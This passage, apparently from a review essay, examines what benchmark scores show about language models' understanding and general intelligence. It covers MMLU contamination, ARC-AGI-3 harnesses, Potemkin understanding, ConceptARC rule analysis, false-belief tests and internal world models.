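In the third experiment, the models were given the 513 questions again and had to supply either a hidden wrong option or the longest content word in the question, which had been removed. For 72.5 per cent of the questions, on average, a model either produced at least half the words of the hidden option or got the missing word exactly right. The paper concludes that models have memorized the vast majority of the sampled questions, which is too strong. It compares success on the missing words with the chance of picking a word at random, about 0.002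 per cent, but a good reader can fill many gaps from context. Wrong options can be predictable too. If the other three are "true, true", "false, false" and "true, false", the fourth is almost certainly "false, true". The models reproduced a hidden option word for word 14.2 per cent of the time, which is better evidence of memory, though some of these may also have been good guesses.

DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a scoring fault than a finding. It partly reconstructed 76.6 per cent of the hidden options but never got an option or a missing word exactly right, and it scored only 29.2 per cent on the original questions in the second experiment. The paper attributes this to "distributed memorization", but R1 writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. If the scoring program treated the trace as part of the answer, it would find many of the hidden words but never an exact match.

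Some of the models' marks on MMLU probably come from familiarity with the questions, but these experiments do not show how many. Contamination therefore raises the hypothetical 5 per cent towards 60 by an unknown amount.

### What else a score can measure

A model can also pass by picking up clues in questions it has never seen. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical research in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a model names the right disease without the X-ray, it must be using something else, perhaps a phrase in the case notes that often goes with that disease. Researchers have looked for similar shortcuts with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles built around simple concepts.

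A test that a model can pass in this way has poor construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Construct validity depends on who takes the test. A person who can state a grammar rule can usually apply it, so an examiner might reasonably test only one of the two. A model may be able to state the rule but not apply it, a pattern some researchers call Potemkin understanding, so its correct answer is weaker evidence that it understands the rule.

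Psychologists assess construct validity partly by looking at how scores on different tests go together. If several tests depend on one capacity, people who have more of it should do better on all of them. In the simplest version,

score on a test = a × capacity + error

where a says how strongly that test depends on the capacity. A statistical procedure called factor analysis works backwards from many people's scores to the capacities that best account for them.

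In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that this procedure goes wrong with language models. Models with more weights do better at almost everything, so the main "capacity" it finds is largely a stand-in for size. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, spelling, arithmetic and shoe size would rise together because all three increase with age, and it would be a mistake to infer that one talent was behind them.

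Computer scientists use a rival method that compresses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses these to predict its scores on other tasks. This method ignores measurement error, so it also fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences capacities, and capacities influence scores with some error. Kearns compares all three on public results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, using the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The combined model fitted the scores better than factor analysis on measures that penalize complexity, and the factor that stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method. This suggests that the scores reflect something broader than skill at one benchmark, but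 predicting further scores well does not establish whether it should be called reasoning.

Kearns also suggests that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate, by the law of large numbers. This works only if the benchmarks go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that a system without understanding has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test, one with understanding has a 95 per cent chance, and each result is independent of the others. Five passes would raise the probability of understanding from 50 to 91 per cent. But if the same 60 per cent of systems without understanding pass every test, perhaps because all five benchmarks were in their training text, the last four passes add no support.

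### One model, two scores

Contamination is less of a worry with ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, scored 62.7 per cent on non-public games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

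The first harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the harness made more difference than the setting. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the first harness and 98.6 with the second. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2 and 96.7.

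The second harness let the model keep the results of its earlier reasoning, which a person playing a game does without trying, but it did not solve any of the games. Playing with the first harness is more like playing with severe amnesia and a notebook. The higher score is therefore probably better evidence of whether Astra can work out the rules of a new game, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies. People have already confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the first harness.

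In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools. But Astra wrote the tools itself, so this differs from a harness that sends a delivery problem to a route planner that engineers wrote.

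ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number taken by about 500 members of the public. With the second harness and the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This rules out trying moves at random until something happens, which is one way to win without working out the rules. Other ways remain possible. For instance, some of the games are public, so a developer could train a model on many similar ones. All the games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most other problems. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

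### When a failure hides a capacity

The first harness had made earlier models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

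Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular conditions. Someone who loses the thread of a long sentence may know the grammar but have run out of memory. With a memorized answer, performance instead exceeds competence. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction, because a gap between their scores may come from the test conditions.

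How strongly a failed test counts against a capacity depends on how often systems with that capacity would fail. In the first invented example, 5 of the systems that understand and 95 of the others fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system understands from 50 to 5 per cent. If a bad set-up made 40 of the systems that understand fail, there would be 135 failures, and the chance would fall only to 30 per cent.

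A low score alone does not show why a model failed. When GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored under 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how they had played (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

In 2024, Andrew Lampinen examined another misleading failure. Earlier research had suggested that people handle sentences with several nested clauses more reliably than language models do. But the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither before seeing the sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the human training, they did better than the people had, even on more deeply nested sentences.

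The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One is treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks a capacity when some other feature of the test caused the failure. The other is dismissing a strategy that works merely because people use a different one.

These warnings are useful, but anyone who believes that a model has a capacity can also use the distinction to blame its failures on the set-up. That explanation deserves to be taken seriously if the failure goes away when the supposed obstacle is removed, as happened with both the games and the nested sentences, provided that the help doesn't give away the answer. If a prompt explained how to parse the very sentences on the test, correct answers wouldn't show that the model could already parse them.

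### From the same answers to the same process

Even a test that no system could pass without a general capacity might leave open how the system does it. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to a common argument for a shared mechanism. They are writing about neural networks as models of the brain, but the argument has the same form for language models:

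1. If a model works as people do, its behaviour will match theirs.
2. Its behaviour matches theirs.
3. So the model works as people do.

Concluding that a language model understands or plans like a human because it passes a test is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since someone may have washed the street. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and always show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so opening one doesn't show how the other works.

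They also find that researchers reason inconsistently about matches and mismatches between neural networks and people. For example, a change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers who had taken earlier matches as a sign that the network worked like human vision usually say that it needs different training or some further mechanism, rather than concluding that it works differently. This is sometimes reasonable, but matches should raise their confidence only if mismatches could lower it.

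Scientists seldom claim to be giving a proof, and evidence can make a conclusion more likely without proving it, as a wet street does for rain. Guest and Martin reply that probabilistic reasoning faces the same limits, and they are right about the clocks. A clockwork clock and a digital one are equally likely to show the correct time, so seeing the correct time, however often, is no evidence of which kind it is. Behaviour is evidence for one mechanism over another only when the two would probably behave differently.

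The best reply to their objection is that fewer mechanisms can pass a harder test, and those that can are likely to be more alike. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle. Of the three ways of multiplying, for example, only the column method would pass a timed test with ten-digit numbers.

Brain recordings provide some evidence for this. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews research in which networks that were better at their tasks had activations that better predicted recordings from people's and animals' brains. Some of the similarities are quite specific. Networks trained only to classify photographs develop units near the input that respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the first visual area of the cortex do.

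Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the principle for networks made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear step to each one, for example by replacing negative results with zero. Two networks are "weakly aligned" at a layer if weighted sums of one network's activations, plus constants, give the other's. They are "strongly aligned" if individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. (These terms are unrelated to weak and strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense.) Suppose that two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and that the task cannot be done without the nonlinear step in at least m of the d units in the earlier layer. Then

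share of units that match ≥ m / d

If the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80 per cent of the layer's units have an exact counterpart in the other network. A harder task requires more units, so more of them must match. According to a second theorem, if the networks have no redundant units and align at the final layer, they almost always align at the earlier layers too.

These theorems do not yet cover a person and a language model. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to determine whether brains and trained networks are as free of redundancy as the second theorem requires. That theorem also assumes that the networks' final layers closely agree on every input, a much stronger condition than choosing the same answers on a multiple-choice exam. Cao and Yamins state their principle for networks of a fixed size, but a larger network has room for more solutions, including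 ones that depend on storing far more text than any student could.

A more basic problem is that making a test harder may rule out the human process too. If the numbers have millions of digits and the time limit is strict, column multiplication is too slow, and the methods that are fast enough rely on mathematics that nobody uses to multiply on paper. In chess, the strongest players have for decades been programs that examine millions of positions. Harder tests favour efficient processes, and the processes people use are efficient only for a system with human memory and speed.

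The variety of tests matters as well as their difficulty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do the same with new photographs. This shows that the pigeons had not just memorized the old ones. But the new photographs tested the same skill, so the results are little evidence that a pigeon has a concept of a person that it can use for anything else.

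Passing hard and varied tests can be good evidence that a language model uses some general process, but it does not by itself favour a human-like process over other general ones. To distinguish between them, researchers need measures such as timing and types of error, on which a person and an efficient machine would probably differ.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that broad performance is sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because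 no individual person achieves either. They also do not require a humanlike way of thinking, because the human brain is only one kind of mind.

Chen and his colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first includes ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say the leading models have reached the first two tiers.

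Their argument is largely about fairness. They argue that we do not look inside other people's heads to check for understanding, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than the models have already provided. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." They think it would be anthropocentric bias to ask more of a machine than of a person.

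A commenter on the same page, signing as Tim Maudlin, replies that taking account of what we know about people and machines isn't bias. A quick look is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery, but not if we know that some people have worked hard to make convincing imitations. This seems right. The same exam result might justify 95 per cent confidence in a student and 61 per cent in a model, because the student cannot have memorized a large part of the internet. But this is a reason to test models on harder and less familiar problems, not to ignore how they behave.

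Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who also replied in *Nature*, think that Chen and his colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which originally required robust competence in a wide range of environments. They add that similar answers can hide different processes. In research they cite, models and people often gave news sources the same reliability rating. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers. This difference is real, but it is itself a difference in behaviour, and it was found with a better behavioural test than comparing final ratings, which was too crude to reveal it.

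They also say that current systems generalize poorly to new situations and struggle with long tasks. Astra's results a few months later weaken that claim, at least for games with fixed rules. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer. Chen and his colleagues start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If that is what general intelligence means, performing well on a broad range of tasks nearly amounts to having it, and the evidence for it is strong. But general intelligence in that sense is little evidence of understanding in the sense that concerned Block and Searle, who thought a system could perform well and understand nothing.

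*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, rejects the comparison between people and models as two black boxes. Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. In Vannacci's view, token prediction is enough to explain what the models do, and only behaviour that it cannot fully explain would be evidence of general intelligence.

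That standard is too demanding. No behaviour could meet it, because everything a language model does results from its mechanism, as would any understanding it had. Saying that a model "predicts tokens" also leaves out how it arrives at its predictions, which could be by retrieving a stored answer or by working one out. And explaining everything a person says in terms of neurons would not show that the person didn't understand it.

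## What understanding requires and what the tests have found

People who agree about a model's test results can still disagree about whether it understands, because they mean different things by the word. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute cite a 2022 survey in which 480 researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They argue that people understand through concepts, which are internal models of things, events and situations, while language models rely on statistical patterns. They also suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems.

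### Four accounts of understanding

A canal lock is a chamber with gates at both ends that raises and lowers boats between two levels of water. What would it take to understand how one works?

On the ability account, to understand something is to be reliably able to explain it, apply it and extend it. Someone understands canal locks if they can explain why the gates stay shut until the water on both sides is level, take a boat through, and work out what would happen if the lower gates leaked. Consistent success at such tasks, including unfamiliar ones, would therefore prove understanding. As a definition, this account faces Block's objection that a machine could give sensible replies by looking them all up.

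The internal-model account requires a system to represent how the water level in a lock depends on the gates and sluices, and to use that representation when it answers. A trainee who had memorized every answer in a lock-keeper's manual would not qualify, even with full marks. Consistent answers across very different questions would be evidence of an internal model. A causal intervention would provide stronger evidence. If changing the activations that represent the water level also changed what a model said about the gates, the model would be using that representation.

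The human-process account requires a system to reach its answers the way people do, at some stated level of detail. A program that solved the equations for water pressure might answer perfectly and still fail this requirement. Supporters of the account would want evidence about timing, errors and intermediate steps.

On the experience account, understanding must be conscious or embodied. The conscious version requires the system to have a subjective experience of seeing why the gates won't open. The embodied version requires it to connect its words to perception and action, as someone does who has leaned on a gate and felt it hold. A robot with cameras and arms might satisfy the embodied version but not the conscious one.

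In *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), Ariel Goldstein and Gabriel Stanovsky imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible benchmark but seems to have no subjective experience. They argue that people disagree about whether it understands largely because they disagree about the role of consciousness in understanding. If understanding requires consciousness, even passing every benchmark would not show that the chatbot understands. Proof would require a theory of which physical systems are conscious, and no such theory is generally accepted.

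### Is it chauvinism to require a human process?

Critics of the human-process account call it chauvinism. It would deny understanding to Block's Martians merely because their minds work differently from ours.

A defender can answer that people learned the word "understand" from human cases. The argument might go as follows:

1. People learned the word from examples of human understanding.
2. A word learned from examples applies only to things that share the underlying nature of those examples.
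3. The underlying nature of human understanding is the human process.
4. So a system with a different process does not understand.

The second premise is true of some words. People learned "gold" from samples of a yellow metal, and iron pyrites isn't gold, however similar it looks, because it is made of different atoms. But people learned "fly" from birds and insects and readily applied it to aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings. The argument is incomplete without a reason to think that "understand" is more like "gold" than like "fly". The third premise also has to specify a level of detail at which people share a process.

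The answer therefore does not show that understanding requires a human process, but it does suggest a weaker claim. People developed tests of understanding on other people, and the tests may be reliable only for systems that make mistakes the way people do. If so, a different process would be a reason to distrust the test, even if that process were compatible with understanding.

### When a definition is enough

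*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this claim into a formal argument. Its example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Nobody could check a person's judgement on every possible poem, but a correct definition usually convinces us that the person knows what a haiku is. This works because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

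Let X be all the strings of text relevant to a concept. An interpretation f labels each of them valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

No human who misunderstands the concept answers every question in S correctly. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might have. If F_l is the same as F_h, S works as a keystone for models too. But F_l may include an interpretation under which a model defines a haiku correctly and still accepts poems with the wrong number of syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

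The two sets don't have to be identical. Even if models misunderstand a concept in ways people don't, a keystone works for them as long as no model that misunderstands the concept can answer all of its questions correctly. Examiners who knew how models tend to go wrong could therefore repair a human test by adding questions that catch those errors.

To look for Potemkin understanding, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly, by asking it to say whether something was an example, produce an example that met certain conditions, or edit a passage so that it became an example or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which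 alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the word did not rhyme.

The published rates need some care, because the researchers doubled the error rate on yes-or-no tasks, so that 1 means no better than guessing.

| Task, after a correct definition | Published rate | Errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28 |
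| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40 |

The models were therefore right about 72 per cent of the time on the classification task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is poor for a system that has just defined the concept, but better than the near-total failure that a rate of 0.55 might suggest.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' interpretations of concepts were consistent. A model might consistently apply a slightly wrong interpretation of a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme, such as "shape" and "keep"), or it might have no stable interpretation. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classification contradicted its earlier answer about 32 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so about 30 per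 cent of the time. The average over nine models was 11 per cent.

The paper concludes that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only about 2 per cent of the time but still made errors on 39 per cent of the production tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. R1's errors seem to have been consistent with one another, or to have had causes that the consistency test didn't detect.

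In a more automated test, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded their own answers. The grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time by the researchers' standard. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because either the answer or the grade must be mistaken. But a mistake can also be a slip, which does not show that the model lacks understanding.

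The study's largest gap is that it has no human comparison group. Under the framework, a person who defines a concept correctly can also use it, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then fail to spot it in a real conversation. The bias questions used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts in behavioural science decided which biases the posts contained. Ordinary people who could define the biases might well have disagreed with the experts. The paper gives examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make, but it does not measure how often people make errors on the same tasks.

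The researchers thought one definition might be too easy a keystone, so they added correctly classified examples to it and counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further examples right. The longer keystone helped only modestly. But the standard was strict. If errors were independent, a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

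All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the argument about keystones does not depend on the rates. Anyone who takes a correct definition as proof that a new model understands a concept still assumes that the model can't define the concept without being able to use it.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Potemkin understanding shows up as wrong answers on further questions. A system can also misunderstand a problem and still answer it correctly, and one way to detect this is to ask how it reached its answer. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

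In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for the rule as well as the finished grid, and compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. When the grids were tables of numbers, with a number for each colour, o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles at its medium-effort setting. People, who saw pictures, solved 73 per cent.

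The rules were less alike than the scores. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second one. That rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer. But the code numbers are arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer even though the puzzle looked the same.

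With access to programming tools, about 27 per cent of o3's and Gemini's right answers came with a rule that was wrong or not the one the designers intended. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19 per cent of people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's.

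The difference in format also matters, because a person given a table of numbers might look for patterns in the numbers too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on this numerical format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results are a good reason to doubt that inference, whatever people would do with the numbers.

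When the models worked with pictures instead of numbers, their scores fell sharply. Even with programming tools, o3 solved only 29 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini 6 per cent. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini for 24 per cent. They often recognized the concept but failed to draw the correct grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size. Scoring the grids alone would have overstated the models' ability with numbers and understated it with pictures.

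All this assumes that the stated rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. Rule and grid agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked, which is useful but not conclusive evidence, since a rule made up afterwards to fit the grid would also agree with it. The researchers also ran the same 48 puzzles three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of the cases they could compare. A claim such as "Claude solves this puzzle by counting rare colours" may therefore be true of only some attempts.

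A more direct way to expose a bad rule is to test it on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. This inconsistency would not show up in a benchmark with one test grid per puzzle.

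Despite these numbers, the model may have grasped something. If it had had the same 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). Its successes were concentrated in certain puzzles, which suggests that it had found a rule that worked throughout for some puzzles, and that for many others it had a partial rule or applied the right one unreliably.

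More examples can make a system much more consistent. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on only these puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and in 58 per cent when given 24, well ahead of Qwen. On the ability account, the small network understands these transformations better than Qwen does, but it needs many more examples of each one and can't explain any of them.

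### False beliefs

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children understand other people's minds. In one story, Sam finds a closed bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". A child who says Sam will expect chocolate has distinguished what Sam believes from what is true.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve such stories, and suggested that an ability to track other people's beliefs might have emerged in them spontaneously. Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn regardless of the label. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe the bag was full of chocolate. It had apparently responded to the story's familiar pattern without accounting for what Sam could see.

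Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, used a stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks included a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so it could no longer succeed by answering "chocolate" whenever that word was on the label. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier research, while GPT-3.5 passed 20 per cent. Ullman's changes therefore exposed a weakness in one model that other models need not have.

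Later in 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues found a gap like the one between defining a concept and using it. In one story from their test, SimpleToM, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a shop, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Most models could say that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they often failed to predict that she would therefore pay for the crisps. GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly only 49.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 93.5 per cent when the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer about what the character knew and prompted it to reason about the character's state of mind. So GPT-4o could make the connection but didn't reliably do so unprompted, whereas a person who understood Mary's situation would hardly need the reminder.

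In 2025, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argued that researchers disagree about these tests partly because they have not decided what a model has to match. Some expect it to match only people's behaviour, which is close to the ability account, while others expect it to match the computations behind that behaviour, which is close to the human-process account.

In another 2025 study, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined the internal activations of a Llama model as it read stories about two characters who each change something and may not see what the other does. They found that the model tags each character, object and state with markers for their order in the story. When a question asks what a character believes, the model uses these markers to look up the matching state. When the researchers moved activations from one story into another, the model's answers changed as they should if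 it works this way. This is good evidence that the model uses an internal record of who believes what, at least in very simple stories. The researchers did not compare the mechanism with anything in people.

### A map of Manhattan

A system may also answer correctly without any coherent internal model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, nearly all of its moves are legal. It would appear to have mastered the rules if its moves were checked one at a time.

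Their main experiment used directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers on sequences that gave a start and destination, followed by turns such as "north, east, east". One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. Its activations also contained enough information for a simple classifier to name the taxi's current intersection correctly 91 per cent of the time.

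The researchers then checked whether the network's answers were consistent. If two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same turns are possible from then on. The network often allowed a series of turns after one route but ruled it out after the other, and it scored 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a true map scores 1. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by another network's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

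Requiring an exact map may be too strict, since people often draw distorted maps of cities they can navigate well. But people can usually cope with a closed road, and the network trained on shortest routes rarely could. When the researchers gave each turn a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by another legal turn at random, only 8 per cent of its routes were still valid.

A network trained on random wandering did much better, scoring 0.50 on the test with two routes. Even when each turn had a 50 per cent chance of being replaced, 97 per cent of its routes were valid. Coherence and flexibility improved together, but the network handled most detours with a map that was still far from coherent, so a system may need only a partly correct internal model to perform a task reliably.

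The researchers found the same pattern in general-purpose language models. They gave the models puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, the further clues it accepted often differed between the two sets. It scored 0.21 for consistency, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. The result may not hold for current models, since those tested are now old. But it does show that a model can solve every puzzle and still be inconsistent about which seatings are possible.

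### Kepler and Newton

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions accurately, but he did not know the law of gravity that explains the ellipses. Isaac Newton discovered that law later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law or, like Kepler, predicts them without it.

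Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. A system that already represented Newton's law should learn this quickly, because the force follows from the law. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

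Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the fault lay in the set-up. The earlier transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it treated two neighbouring positions as unrelated. Newton's law says that the force between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance r between them:

F ∝ 1/r²

A network without a good map of space can't calculate r, let alone the force. So Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

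They also varied how much of the planet's past the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. In Newton's physics, the present position and the one just before it are enough to calculate the next, if the time between them is short. Liu and colleagues report that when the network had only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces.

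This is good evidence that transformers can learn such a law, but not that the original transformer did. It also supports the broader point that accurate predictions don't show which internal model a network uses. The two networks in the reply could predict the same orbit, one by continuing a curve and the other by calculating a force. To get the Newtonian result, the researchers also had to limit how much of the past the network could see, and they chose that limit because they already knew what Newton's law looks like.

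Kepler surely understood a great deal about planetary motion, though not why the planets move as they do. The internal-model account should therefore allow that a system can understand one aspect of a subject but not another.

### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the distinction between ordinary, unusual, impossible and nonsensical events, which is much closer to everyday understanding. For example, chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, chilling it with snow is unusual but possible, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is nonsensical. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) had shown that people can tell impossible events from nonsensical ones, even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening.

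To find out whether models represent these differences, Lepori and colleagues gave them pairs of sentences that differed only in this respect. For each pair, they subtracted the model's activations for one sentence from its activations for the other, and then averaged the results:

v = average of (activations for the possible event − activations for the impossible event)

This average is a direction in the space of activations. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay farther along it. In models with at least two billion weights, these directions separated the categories at least as well as the models' sentence probabilities, and often much better. The directions also worked on other researchers' sentences, which involved different kinds of impossibility and nonsense.

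The directions even helped to predict where people disagree. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to people's judgements, and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. For Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, some of the results were:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for ..." | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
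| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes the three cases, but the directions order them correctly, with the doubtful case in the middle. A test based only on sentence probability would have missed this, so here too the outputs revealed less than the model's internal representations.

The evidence that the models use these directions, rather than merely having them, is preliminary. The researchers could steer a model's writing by adding the directions to its activations, but they did not study this in depth. A model could also learn from text that people call certain things impossible without representing why. For example, it could know that nobody stays awake for five years without knowing what lack of sleep does to the body. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing this with sentences that break particular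 physical laws.

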